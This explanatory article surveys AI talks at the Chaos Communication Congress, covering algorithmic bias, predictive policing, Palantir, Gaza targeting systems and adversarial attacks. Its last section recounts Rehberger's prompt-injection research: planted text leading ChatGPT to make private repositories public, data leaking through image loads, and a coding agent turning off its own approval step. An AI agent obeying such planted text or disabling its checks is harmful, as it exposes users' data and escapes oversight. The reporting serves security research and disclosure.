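# Talks on machine learning, algorithmic bias and large language models at the Chaos Communication Congress

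## What is the Congress, and what kinds of AI talk has it hosted?

The Chaos Communication Congress is a four-day conference on technology and society held in Germany each year between Christmas and New Year. The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hacker association, organises it with volunteers. Editions are numbered, so 32C3 was the 32nd Congress, in 2015, and 39C3 was the 39th, in 2025. The club's *36C3* call for participation, for the 2019 edition, describes the Congress as the longest-running IT security conference in Germany and the biggest hacker gathering in Europe. The club's *CCC invites all model citizens to 40C3* (2026) gives the number of visitors as over 16,000.

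Speakers have discussed AI at the Congress since at least the mid-2010s, and many have talked about surveillance, policing and corporate power. It is harder to say whether this community mainly thinks about AI in those terms, partly because different people decide what goes into each of the Congress's several programmes.

### How a talk gets onto a stage

The main programme, or Fahrplan (German for "timetable"), starts with an open call. Speakers submit a description and pick a track (a subject area such as Security or Science), and a team of experts curates each track. For 36C3, the description was the main basis for accepting or rejecting a talk. The organisers rejected anything that marketed a product but allowed talks that speakers had already given elsewhere if they were up to date. Speakers and organisers are unpaid, though speakers of full talks get in free. Some speakers are invited.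 For 37C3 (2023), erdgeist (2023), in *Chaos Communication Congress*, announced more than a hundred talks on three stages, which experts in six tracks would choose from submissions and invited speakers.

A place on a main stage shows that a few reviewers thought a talk worth the audience's time, not that the Chaos Computer Club shares the speaker's opinion. Attendees don't vote on which talks are accepted, but they influence the timetable through a website that the organisers call the halfnarp. According to the club's *Klickt euch glücklich im halfnarp* (2026), visitors click the accepted talks they want to see, and the planners use the clicks to work out which talks should not run at the same time or in halls far apart.

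The Chaos Computer Club's *40C3* (2026) invites anyone in the community to contribute five-minute lightning talks and self-organised sessions alongside the Fahrplan. Some groups also run their own programmes. The Haecksen (2025), for example, had a workshop room at 39C3 and put out a separate call for interactive formats instead of lectures.

Volunteers interpret every talk on the main stages live, and the recordings are published on media.ccc.de, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Call for Interpreters* (2026). Entries in the club's *38C3* (2024) archive carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share and adapt the recording if they credit its source. The Haecksen, however, neither streamed nor recorded their workshops. Anyone who judges the Congress from its archive will therefore see mostly lectures, and a workshop where people built something with AI may leave only a schedule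 entry.

### What the speakers mean by AI

Most of these talks concern machine learning, which means building software by fitting a model to examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules by hand. A talk at 38C3 (2024) is a harmless example. Theo Döllmann had about a billion data points on train journeys and wanted to predict, before a passenger books, whether a connection will work. Nobody can write down all the rules for when a German train is late, so Döllmann looked for factors that go along with delays, fitted a model to them, and set out to test how well the model worked. The organisers put the talk under Science.

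How the fitting works was the whole subject of a 45-minute session at the same Congress, which a speaker by the name of iblech gave outside the curated tracks. In the description that accompanies the Chaos Computer Club's listing of *Wondrous mathematics* (2024), iblech explains that programmers of an artificial neural network specify its rough structure and supply training data, but write no code that governs its behaviour. The learning relies on a mathematical breakthrough from the end of the 17th century, which is to say calculus. A network contains a great many adjustable numbers. Take one of them, *w*, and let *E* be the size of the network's errors on the training data. The derivative of *E* with respect to *w* gives the direction in which the error grows, so the training program moves *w* a small step the other way:

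$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{dE}{dw}$$

Here *η* is the size of the step. If raising *w* would increase the errors, the derivative is positive and the program lowers *w*. It adjusts all the numbers at once and repeats this until the errors stop shrinking.

iblech promised to explain this one thing well, so that people could follow the other neural-network talks, and warned anyone who had read Michael Nielsen's introductory book on the subject that they would learn nothing new. The description has no politics in it. It does say that some of the greatest problems of neural networks come directly from the way they learn, and it is easy to see how. The procedure rewards whatever reduces the error. If past decisions in the training data were unfair, copying the unfairness reduces the error too, and there is no line of code in which a critic could find it.

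A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has gone through this procedure on large amounts of text to learn to continue text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. An AI agent is an LLM that can also use software and take several steps on a user's behalf. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result goes back into the text that the model continues.

### From 2015 to the gap in 2022

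Andreas Dewes at 32C3 and Aylin Caliskan at 33C3 (2016) gave early talks on data and discrimination. In *34C3*, a report for the newspaper *Die Zeit*, Patrick Beuth (2017) called AI a central theme of the 2017 Congress (34C3), which had several talks on self-learning machines, their effects on society and how to control them.

The science-fiction author Charles Stross warned in the opening speech that people must master these systems before the systems master them. Beuth's examples of the danger are state propaganda tailored to the individual, forged video and audio, and software that uses detailed knowledge of a person to keep them at the screen. The next day, the AI researchers Hendrik Heuer and Karen Ullrich spoke about bias in systems already in use. Heuer described some models as "a kind of money laundering for prejudices", because they make discrimination in the training data look like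 a neutral calculation. Markus Beckedahl, founder of the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, wanted democratically legitimate watchdogs, somewhere between data protection authorities and cartel offices, to make automated decisions traceable in areas such as lending and health, even if that meant giving up some trade secrets. Katharine Jarmul, who advised companies on machine learning, showed hackers how to trick it and urged them to do so for good purposes, such as evading surveillance.

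Beuth also quotes the comic novelist Marc-Uwe Kling, whose story comes closest to the idea of an AI that escapes human control. Even this story makes fun of a committee of bureaucrats, who have to decide whether to switch on a self-improving intelligence far superior to its makers. They switch it on after somebody points out that they have already paid for it.

Nearly everyone in the article talks about power in some form. But Beuth was writing a short newspaper piece on a single theme, and he picked speakers who fitted it. The article is good evidence that AI had become prominent at the Congress by 2017, but much weaker evidence about the talks he left out.

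After 36C3, the numbered series stopped for four years. The CCC held online events called rC3 ("remote chaos experience") in 2020 and 2021, and its list of past editions has no entry for 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but there was no Congress that December, so speakers could not discuss it at one until 37C3, thirteen months later. The community did meet before then, at the CCC's Chaos Communication Camp in the summer of 2023.

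### Where the organisers put AI in 2023

AI had no track of its own at 37C3, and the schedule in the Chaos Computer Club's *Events by track* shows the AI talks spread across the programme. The table includes a talk if its title or the opening words of its summary mention AI, machine learning, neural networks, chatbots or deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video of a person, made with machine learning).

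| Track | Talks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, Politics & Society | 6 | AI in the classroom; "Rettet uns die KI?" ("Will AI save us?"); data on refugees, including migration forecasts |
| Science | 4 | "Synthetic Sentience"; "Hacking Neural Networks"; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |
| Art & Beauty | 2 | "Self-cannibalizing AI"; an artist on AI as a "creative adversary" |
| Sustainability & Climate Justice | 2 | "KI – Macht – Ungleichheit" ("AI – power – inequality"); an introduction to deep learning models |
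| Security | 1 | What LLMs mean for the safety of their users |
| Hardware & Making | 0 | |

Ethics is the largest group, but it has only six of the fifteen talks. The rule is crude and leaves out a talk on autonomous weapons, listed under Art & Beauty, and one on police software from the American company Palantir, listed under Ethics. Adding both would make the list more political.

Track labels are only a rough guide to a talk's content. Speakers choose a track when they submit, so the label reflects their idea of the talk as well as the curators'. "KI – Macht – Ungleichheit", with power in its title, was under Sustainability, while a talk on manipulating chatbots with language, which could have passed for a security talk, was under Ethics. The Science talks are harder to discount. The summary of one, on looking inside a neural network, opens with a reference to years of doomsday talk about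 AI, followed by an offer to show the audience the insides. The AlphaFold talk was about whether machine learning had changed structural biology forever, "or not". Both talks dealt with what the technology does and how well, and the organisers gave such questions room on the main stages.

### Joscha Bach and AI as a theory of mind

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, is the speaker furthest from the political framing. According to his biography in the Chaos Computer Club's *Speaker* listing, he earned his doctorate in Osnabrück in 2008, did research at Harvard, MIT and Intel Labs, and designed MicroPsi, a computer model of how cognition and motivation fit together. His main claim, stated most directly in the abstract of his 38C3 talk *Self Models of Loving Grace*, is that AI is both engineering and the most important philosophical project ever undertaken, an attempt to explain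 the mind by recreating it. The idea is appealing because a theory of mind precise enough to run as a program can visibly fail, unlike most theories of mind.

A year earlier, at 37C3, Joscha Bach's talk *Synthetic Sentience* started from the success of LLMs and image models. These systems match many human abilities through text prediction and correlations between text and images, but they work very differently from human minds. This leaves open whether general intelligence needs consciousness, a body or motives of its own. If it does, systems of this kind may run into a limit. Bach called the limits unclear. He proposed translating what neuroscience, philosophy, psychology and various cultural traditions have said about consciousness into the concepts of AI, and comparing them.

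The 38C3 talk then turned to feeling. In Bach's account, a mind keeps a model of its environment and a model of itself. When the fit between the two models changes, a motivational system responds by rearranging the self-model, and emotion arises in the self-model as this happens. Because nothing in this description requires nerve cells, Bach can go on to ask whether a machine could be conscious and whether people might extend their own selves beyond biology. He poses these as questions, but only someone who already thinks a computation could be a mind would consider them open.

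His critics reject that assumption. At 39C3 Yogi Jaeger, a philosopher and former experimental biologist, and a co-host who goes by LJ offered a workshop, *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth and Neofeudal Ideology* (2025). In their announcement they object that Bach's 38C3 talk reduced the human mind to software. Jaeger's research concerns why a living organism is nothing like a machine, and if he is right, Bach's programme fails at the first step. But Jaeger and LJ spend most of the announcement arguing that hopes of merging with or yielding to superior machines are a salvation myth that serves a small, rich elite. That argument doesn't settle whether a self-model can feel anything.

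They also write that the 39C3 programme had included another talk by Bach, which was cancelled after emails between him and Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and sex offender, were published. They say the affair set off a wider debate in the community about the politics of such ideas. By the end of 2025, even the least political strand of AI talk at the Congress had therefore become political for at least some of the people there.

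### 39C3 and the programme for 40C3

Several talks on the main stages of 39C3 were political. In *All Creatures Welcome* (2025), the civil-liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst highlighted talks on military AI in Gaza and on Palantir. Another talk, "AI Agent, AI Spy", treated agents built into operating systems as a form of surveillance. The self-organised sessions were more mixed. The Chaos Computer Club's *Tag ai* page lists the ones their hosts tagged "ai". Between 5 pm and 7:30 pm on the third day, sessions began on building a small LLM, brainstorming "direct action" against AI, opposing AI cameras on a Hamburg square, and hacking AI that runs on small devices.

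40C3 will take place in the Hamburg exhibition halls from 27 to 30 December 2026, with the motto "Model Citizens". The club explains the motto in political terms, saying that the model citizens of the past have left the planet in a precarious state and that the Congress should look for new models of society. The announcement does not mention AI, although it would be natural to read the motto as a pun on AI models. The schedule came out on 6 December and has two hundred talks by three hundred speakers on five stages, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Die Kursbuchdruckerei vermeldet* (2026). erdgeist's plan for 37C3 had a little over a hundred talks on three stages, so a larger number of AI talks this year would not by itself mean that the community had become more interested in AI.

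## What did speakers show about algorithms that judge people?

### A hiring model that copies its recruiters

At 32C3, Andreas Dewes explained step by step how algorithms can become prejudiced, two years before Hendrik Heuer compared machine learning to money laundering for prejudices. In his description of the talk, the Chaos Computer Club's *Say hi to your new boss* (2015), Dewes complained that people discuss either the technology of data analysis or its consequences, but rarely both. He wanted to show how an algorithm becomes racist or misogynist, and that this happens in practice when nobody takes care to prevent it. This is usually called algorithmic discrimination, which means that an automated decision system treats a group of people worse, whether or not anyone intended it.

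In his hiring example, an employer wants software to do the recruiters' work and trains a model on old applications, each labelled with the recruiters' decision. If the recruiters marked women down, some good applications from women are labelled "no". A model that accepts one of these is counted as wrong, because the data don't record who would have done the job well.

The obvious repair is to delete the column for gender. This often fails, because the rest of the data can give the gender away. Dewes tested this on commit messages, the short notes that programmers write when they save a change to shared code. According to his slides, his classifier guessed a programmer's gender from them with an error rate of 35%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. He called this a 30% information leakage:

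$$\text{leakage} = \frac{0.50 - 0.35}{0.50} = 0.30$$

On this scale, 0 means that the messages reveal nothing about gender and 1 means that they always reveal it. The word "information" is used loosely here. By the standard measure in information theory, the gender of a random person in an evenly mixed group contains one bit of information, and a guess that is wrong 35% of the time supplies only about 0.07 bits.

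Whether a 30% leak matters depends on what the employer does with the scores. In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women send in equally good applications, and recruiters used to invite 40% of such men and 20% of such women. If everyone is sorted by the classifier's guess, the "probably male" pile holds 650 men and 350 women. Recruiters would have invited 260 of those men and 70 of those women, or 33% of the pile. In the other pile the rate is 27%. A model without a gender column can still pick up this difference, and will score the first pile higher.

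If the employer invited people at random from each pile at those two rates, 30.9% of the men and 29.1% of the women would get an interview, and most of the old discrimination would be gone. But employers usually invite the people with the highest scores. If the employer can interview half the applicants and nothing else separates them, everyone in the first pile gets an interview, including 65% of the men and 35% of the women. Women's chance is then 0.54 times men's, hardly better than the 0.5 under the prejudiced recruiters.

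Nobody can work out that ratio without knowing which applicants are women. An employer who deletes the gender column and keeps no other record of gender leaves the discrimination in place and can no longer detect it. Hackers tend to want companies to hold less data about people, so this need for data is awkward for them. One solution is to give the protected attribute to an auditor but not to the model. The auditor can then apply the four-fifths rule, under which the disadvantaged group's success rate should be at least 0.8 times the other group's. A tool presented in PyCon DE's *Is my AI Recruiting biased?* runs this test on recruiting software. In the example above, the random draw would pass with a ratio of 0.94 and the ranking would fail.

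Dewes also wrote that "in as little as 10 years" algorithms might decide who gets or loses a job, what people pay for health insurance, whether they may enter a country and whom they marry. Those ten years ended in December 2025, and hiring has moved in the direction he predicted. In *Discrimination by AI in algorithmic hiring*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Moira Daviet says that more and more public and private organisations use software to pre-sort applications, because one opening often draws hundreds. Pre-sorting is formally not a hiring decision, but if a recruiter reads only the top 30 of 300 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 270. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes programs that filter job applications as high-risk, but the main duties for that class have yet to take effect.

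### Prejudice in the meaning of words

Dewes's model learned bias by copying biased decisions. At 33C3 a year later, Aylin Caliskan, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, showed that models can also learn bias from ordinary text. She studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. At the time, translation programs, search engines and software that rates whether a text is positive or negative relied on embeddings.

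Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) describe the experiments in a preprint, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They used GloVe, an embedding that anyone could download, which gives each of 2.2 million words a list of 300 numbers. Its makers had fitted it to 840 billion words of web text. Using an existing embedding left the researchers fewer choices that could have skewed the result, and it was closer to what real applications contain.

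They adapted their test from psychology's Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words with two buttons as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely two ideas are linked in a person's mind. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces speed with the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

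Let *A* be a set of pleasant words and *B* a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a single word *w* is its average closeness to *A* minus its average closeness to *B*:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

To compare two sets of words, *X* (say, flowers) and *Y* (insects), the researchers divide the difference between their average associations by the standard deviation of all the associations. This gives the effect size:

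$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w,A,B)}$$

Here is a small example with invented cosines.

| Word | Average closeness to pleasant words | Average closeness to unpleasant words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| moth | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| wasp | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

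The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.05, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.112, so *d* is 0.20 / 0.112, or about 1.79. The largest possible *d* is 2, and 0 means no difference.

With so few words, an effect this large could still be luck. The researchers therefore randomly split the words into two sets of equal size and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four words can form the two sets in six ways, and only the true split gives the full difference, so chance would produce it one time in six. With the 25 flowers and 25 insects in the real test, chance was not a plausible explanation.

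These are the preprint's main results for GloVe:

| What the test compared | Effect size | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant words | 1.50 | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Musical instruments or weapons with pleasant words | 1.53 | below 10⁻⁷ |
| European American or African American names with pleasant words | 1.41 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Male or female names with career rather than family | 1.81 | below 10⁻³ |
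| Mathematics or arts words with male terms | 1.06 | about 10⁻² |
| Science or arts words with male terms | 1.24 | about 10⁻² |

In each row the first group has the stronger association. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers with those from human subjects, because the "subjects" here are words. They repeated the tests on a second embedding, trained on Google News, and again found large effects. In the talk Caliskan added results from a German model, which linked Turkish people with unpleasant words and German people with pleasant ones. A test for the stereotype about East Germans found no effect, and she wondered whether that prejudice had faded from the language.

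An association between words does harm only when a program acts on it. Caliskan's clearest example was machine translation. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", but when Caliskan entered Turkish sentences about a lawyer and a nurse, the translation used "he" for the lawyer and "she" for the nurse. The preprint also describes how a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are would give the same review a lower score if the actors had African American names.

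One can object that some of these associations are accurate. Most nurses in the United States are women, and Caliskan's team could predict the share of women in 50 jobs using only how close the job titles were to female words, with a correlation of 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with census data was 0.84.

Caliskan accepted this. In the description of her talk, *A Story of Discrimination and Unfairness*, she divides the associations into innocent ones, facts about the world that may reflect old injustices, and prejudices that society rejects, and says that algorithms have no good way of telling them apart. The preprint adds that the same association can be useful or harmful depending on the task. A researcher who uses old job advertisements to find out whether men or women did the work needs the link between "nurse" and "woman", but an employer must not use it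 to select applicants. Caliskan therefore opposed "debiasing", the removal of unwanted associations from the embedding, and proposed a separate component to control how a system acts on what it has learned. She argued that people also have biases that they learn not to act on.

Her reply works well for jobs, but the accuracy objection never applied to the result on names, because no statistic about the world makes one set of first names more pleasant than another. An accurate average also doesn't justify calling a particular lawyer "he". Her remedy is weak because a component that blocks prejudiced actions needs somebody to decide what counts as prejudice. According to the preprint, this changes over time and differs between cultures, which was one of its arguments against debiasing.

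Chatbot developers have since taken roughly the approach Caliskan suggested. After an LLM's initial training, they train it further on how to answer. Her test cannot show how well this works, because it measures distances between words, not what a system does with a person's application.

### Forecasting crime and sorting jobseekers

Jennifer Helsby, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Chicago, spoke at 32C3. She worked mainly with police data and had built predictive systems for cities. Her subject included predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. In her slides for *Prediction and Control*, Helsby (2015) granted that human decisions are slow, biased and hard to audit. She described algorithms as fast, but put question marks after "unbiased", "transparent" and "can audit".

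Her main worry about the training data was that a crime database contains only the crimes that police detect. She cited an American Civil Liberties Union figure that US police arrest black people for marijuana offences at 3.73 times the rate for white people. Leaving race out of the data doesn't help much, because race and location are correlated in the United States, so location can still reveal race. Dewes found the same kind of leak in commit messages.

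A forecast built on such records can produce its own evidence. In a simple example, two districts have equal crime, and each of ten patrols records five offences a month. For historical reasons, six patrols work in the first district and four in the second, so the database shows 30 offences against 20. If the software assigns next month's patrols in proportion to these counts, it sends six and four again, and the gap in the records remains. If it treats the first district as a hot spot and sends eight patrols there, the next count is 40 against 10, and the forecast appears to have come true. The loop is strongest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly find by looking. Burglary victims call the police, so burglary records depend less on where the patrols are.

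In a video that Caliskan played at 33C3, the narrator said that dozens of US police departments used a program called PredPol and that officers credited it with reducing crime by up to 30%. Statewatch's *Problems with predictive policing* reports on an analysis of a different system, Chicago's list of people at high risk of being involved in shootings. Being on the list did not significantly reduce a person's chance of becoming a victim or of being arrested for murder, but it did bring more surveillance. This finding supports Helsby's general concern but is weak evidence about PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen.

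At 35C3 (2018), a computer science student who goes by pascoda discussed an algorithmic system that the Austrian employment service, the AMS, had announced that October. The AMS planned to use it to decide which jobseekers get more support and which get less. The talk's title, *Bei gleicher Qualifikation werden Männer bevorzugt* ("Given equal qualifications, men will be preferred"), reverses a sentence in many German-language job advertisements that promises to prefer women. Pascoda said that bias can enter at nearly every stage, from collecting data to designing the output, and also through the definition of success. For example, if success means finding work quickly, people whom employers tend to reject will get low scores, and a service that spends less on low scorers will disadvantage them further. A service could instead use the same score to give these people more help, and pascoda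 said that careful design can improve equality. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, and the dispute moved to the courts.

### Palantir and the German police

By 39C3, the question of who gets into a database in the first place had reached Germany's highest court. One talk at the congress covered police use of Palantir software. The CCC itself supports constitutional complaints on this subject, together with the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organisation that goes to court over civil liberties.

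According to the description of a recorded talk, *Black Box Palantir*, Palantir's program Gotham combines information from separate police databases, and the public, lawmakers and supervisory authorities cannot see exactly how it processes that information. In heise online's *Police Data Analysis*, Franziska Görlitz of the GFF points out that people easily end up in those databases, including witnesses and whistleblowers. Once the police merge the data, software may flag someone who has only reported a crime. An officer then has to judge whether a connection the computer suggests is real, without being able to retrace it.

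Their best evidence is about how the police introduced the software. Constanze Kurz, a spokesperson for the CCC, said in the same article that Bavaria's police tested it for months on real people's data without a legal basis, and that the state's data protection commissioner learned of this from the press. The GFF says the trial lasted a year or more. In a 2023 case about Hesse, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the police may analyse data automatically, but that more extensive analysis requires stricter rules. According to DW, Bavarian law in 2025 still allowed the police to use the software even when there was no sign of danger.

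Görlitz also says that such mass analysis is error-prone and leads to discriminatory results. Given what Dewes and Helsby showed, that is plausible, but outsiders can't count the errors of a program they aren't allowed to inspect. Palantir has answered its critics in a blog post. According to heise online, the company presented itself there as misunderstood and offered talks to selected people if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

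The software has kept spreading despite the complaints. Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia changed their police laws in November 2025 to permit or extend its use, according to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law. Berlin also allows automated analysis of police data, according to *Always more Palantir laws*, re:publica's announcement of a 2026 talk by Kurz and Görlitz.

### Targeting in the Gaza war

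On the third day of 39C3, Rainer Rehak gave the talk "Programmierte Kriegsverbrechen?" ("Programmed war crimes?"). Rehak is a computer scientist and philosopher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and co-chairs an association of computing professionals for peace. In his programme entry, he wrote that the Israeli military's targeting systems show what automated warfare currently looks like, what is wrong with it and why technical people must get involved.

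He presented the analysis again in May 2026, and the *Bericht* (2026) of the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a German data protection association, records it in detail. Rehak describes three systems. Gospel proposes buildings to attack. Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants, based on data such as their communications, movements, payments and family ties. "Where's Daddy?" estimates when a target is at home, where relatives are likely to be as well. A person has to approve each attack but often has only about 20 seconds to do so.

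This system works much like Dewes's hiring model, but with far worse consequences. The score measures resemblance to known members of Hamas, and a civil servant in the Hamas administration may call the same people and take the same routes as a fighter. According to the investigations that Rehak relies on, the system at first found no enemies on some days, and the military lowered the score threshold until it produced targets. If that is right, the number of "militants" depended partly on how many attacks the military wanted to carry out.

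An earlier abstract by Heck and Rehak (2024), in *The Myth of "Targeted Killing"*, reports that about 10% of the people Lavender proposed as targets were civilians, and that commanders found this acceptable. At that rate, a list of 1,000 targets would include about 100 civilians, not counting the families and neighbours killed alongside the targets. Rehak concludes that nobody should call such killings "targeted" or treat the mistakes as accidents, because whoever sets the threshold has accepted those mistakes in advance. He considers the debate about whether a human or a machine decides a distraction. He holds politicians, military leaders and the companies that supply the technology responsible, and regards the practice as a war crime.

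The 10% figure comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, and much of the rest also relies on whistleblowers and documents that outsiders cannot easily check. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools using statements by Israeli officials, interviews, press reports and material that the military had put online, apparently by mistake. It concluded, more cautiously than Rehak, that the tools may be increasing the risk to civilians instead of reducing it.

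The Israeli military "vehemently denies" using AI in the Gaza war in the way news outlets had described, according to Cathy Mulligan's *Artificial intelligence, automated warfare and the Geneva Convention*. The military has called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. The two sides therefore disagree about what the score was for. Most of Rehak's criticism would not apply to a database that analysts consult before making their own inquiries, but it would largely apply if they had only 20 seconds for each name.

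## How did speakers show AI being fooled, and people being fooled by AI?

### Pictures that a machine misreads

People scored by an automated system can rarely inspect it, but they may be able to mislead it. At 34C3, Katharine Jarmul's talk *Deep Learning Blindspots* explained how to do this with adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered on purpose to make a model misclassify them. She showed a turtle that MIT researchers had 3D-printed with a slightly discoloured shell. People still see a turtle, but a popular image-recognition network classified it as a rifle from every angle.

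The best-known way to make such examples, the fast gradient sign method, turns the training procedure around. Instead of adjusting the network's numbers to shrink its error *E*, an attacker changes the input *x* to make the error larger:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x E)$$

For a picture, *x* is the list of pixel values. The gradient ∇ₓ*E* lists the error's derivative with respect to each pixel, and "sign" reduces each derivative to +1 or −1. Every pixel value then changes by the same small amount, *ε*.

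A very simple model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.5 or −0.5, adds up the results and reports a face if the total is above zero. A certain photo scores 3. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative one by 0.01. Each change takes only 0.005 off the score, but together they take off

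$$1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 5$$

and the score falls to −2, so the model no longer reports a face. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.16. Real networks are more complicated than this, and Jarmul said that researchers disagreed about why they are so easy to fool. Some thought that networks behave almost like the simple model above, others that they have pockets in which they have learned very little.

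The formula requires access to the network, which outsiders usually lack. Jarmul described how an attacker can get around this by sending the system many inputs, recording its answers and training a copy on them. Examples that fool the copy often fool the original too. In the research she cited, this worked 84% to 97% of the time, usually with fewer than 6,000 queries.

Most work on the subject dealt with malicious attacks, and Jarmul wanted hackers to find better uses for the techniques. Her first suggestion was to fool surveillance systems, which she said disproportionately affect people who most likely couldn't be at the Congress. She also suggested that hackers hide private messages in images, evade predatory advertising, corrupt the data companies hold about them, and test deployed systems just to learn how they work. She urged Europeans to use their data protection rights to ask companies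 about automated decisions, and to share the answers.

Jarmul had tried the method on Facebook. She trained a small model to tell people from cats, used it to alter a photo of herself and uploaded versions with larger and larger values of *ε*. Facebook kept inviting her to tag herself until it no longer found a face, by which point the photo was visibly noisy. A specialist told her that Facebook was probably using an older statistical method to detect faces, and she concluded that images altered using her neural network could fool that method too. This is weak evidence, because she didn't report trying random noise of the same strength, which might also have hidden the face.

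Fooling AI is also harder with surveillance footage than with an uploaded photo, because the operator can store the footage and run a better model on it later. The person filmed therefore has to fool future models as well.

One listener asked whether hackers would only be doing quality assurance for the AI companies. Jarmul called it a cat-and-mouse game and said she would rather play it than give up. Another listener asked how to protect a model. She said not much could be done, but developers could mix adversarial examples into the training data, so that attackers need more attempts, and perhaps reject inputs that look odd. In 2025 and 2026 such training was still the main defence for image classifiers. It has improved, but it works reliably only against limited kinds of change, requires more computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

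### Instructions hidden in data

Jarmul had less success with language. She used a program to alter a film review, and the result fooled her model but was nonsense. Attackers don't have this difficulty with LLMs, which they can fool with ordinary sentences. Johann Rehberger, a security tester who used to lead a team that attacked Microsoft's Azure cloud to find its weaknesses, opened his 37C3 talk with a picture of a panda. ChatGPT took it for a monkey because the picture contained text describing it as a monkey.

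Rehberger's *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS* dealt mainly with prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an LLM reads and the model follows it as an instruction. Because an LLM has no memory of earlier requests, the software around it joins the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any web page or document into one text, which the model continues. Nothing in this text reliably separates instructions from data, so a user who asks for a summary of a web page may get whatever the page's author told the model to write.

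Rehberger compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which somebody types a command into a field meant for something else, such as a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending their own command to the database separately from what the user typed. Rehberger had worked on database software at Microsoft and said he knew how to prevent SQL injection every time, but nobody knew how to do the same for prompt injection. Developers can filter suspicious text or have a second model check the first, but he didn't count this as real security. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once.

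When chatbots could only write, a successful injection mostly produced false text, such as a fake malware warning with a phone number to call. Plug-ins, which connected chatbots to other services, made injections more dangerous. In one of Rehberger's videos, ChatGPT had access to his account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. When he asked it to read a web page containing an injection, it made all his private projects public. OpenAI removed that plug-in. Another plug-in passed the contents of an email to an attacker. Its maker fixed the problem within 24 hours, and OpenAI began to require plug-ins to ask for confirmation before such actions.

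A chatbot could leak data even without a plug-in. Many chat windows automatically loaded pictures from the internet, and the request for a picture could carry part of the conversation to whoever ran the server. Microsoft responded by limiting the sites its chatbot could load pictures from. Google already had such a limit, but Rehberger and two colleagues got around it through one of Google's own services, and Google fixed that too. According to the CCC's transcript, Rehberger said every company he told about the leak fixed it except OpenAI, which at first didn't think it was worth fixing. OpenAI had started to block it only about ten days before the talk.

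By 39C3, Rehberger's targets were AI agents that write code or operate a computer. He had reported more than two dozen security holes in AI coding assistants in August 2025, according to the CCC's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025). In each attack, planted text reached the model, the model used the victim's permissions for the attacker's purposes, and the software carried out the command without asking anyone. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, also at 39C3, Tiwari and Whittaker discussed agents built into operating systems.

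The table shows how five cases stood at the time of the talk, as described by Rehberger (2025), in *Agentic ProbLLMs*.

| Product | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use (Anthropic) | A web page could get the agent to download and run malware | Anthropic closed the report and pointed to its existing risk warning |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Commands that needed no approval could leak data | Reported 26 May 2025, fixed by 6 June |
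| Amazon Q Developer | A command that needed no approval could run any other command | Reported 5 July 2025, fixed 17 July |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | The agent could turn off its own approval step | Fixed 12 August 2025 |
| Gemini models (Google) | The models follow instructions in characters that people cannot see | First reported February 2024, not fixed in the models themselves |

Asked about the fixes, Rehberger said attackers couldn't get around them by rewording the planted text, heise online's *39C3* reports. This makes sense for a fix like Microsoft's or Amazon's, which changes what the surrounding software allows. The model may still follow the planted text, but the command it writes no longer runs unchecked. Such a fix blocks only one route of attack, and each new tool an agent can use may allow others.

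To show how the holes could combine, Rehberger built AgentHopper, a virus that passes from one code project to the next when developers let their agents work on infected code. He kept this proof of concept to a demonstration project and had to approve each spread himself. Companies had fixed many of the holes by the time of the talk. His slides give no success rates, so they don't show how often the attacks would work against an ordinary developer.

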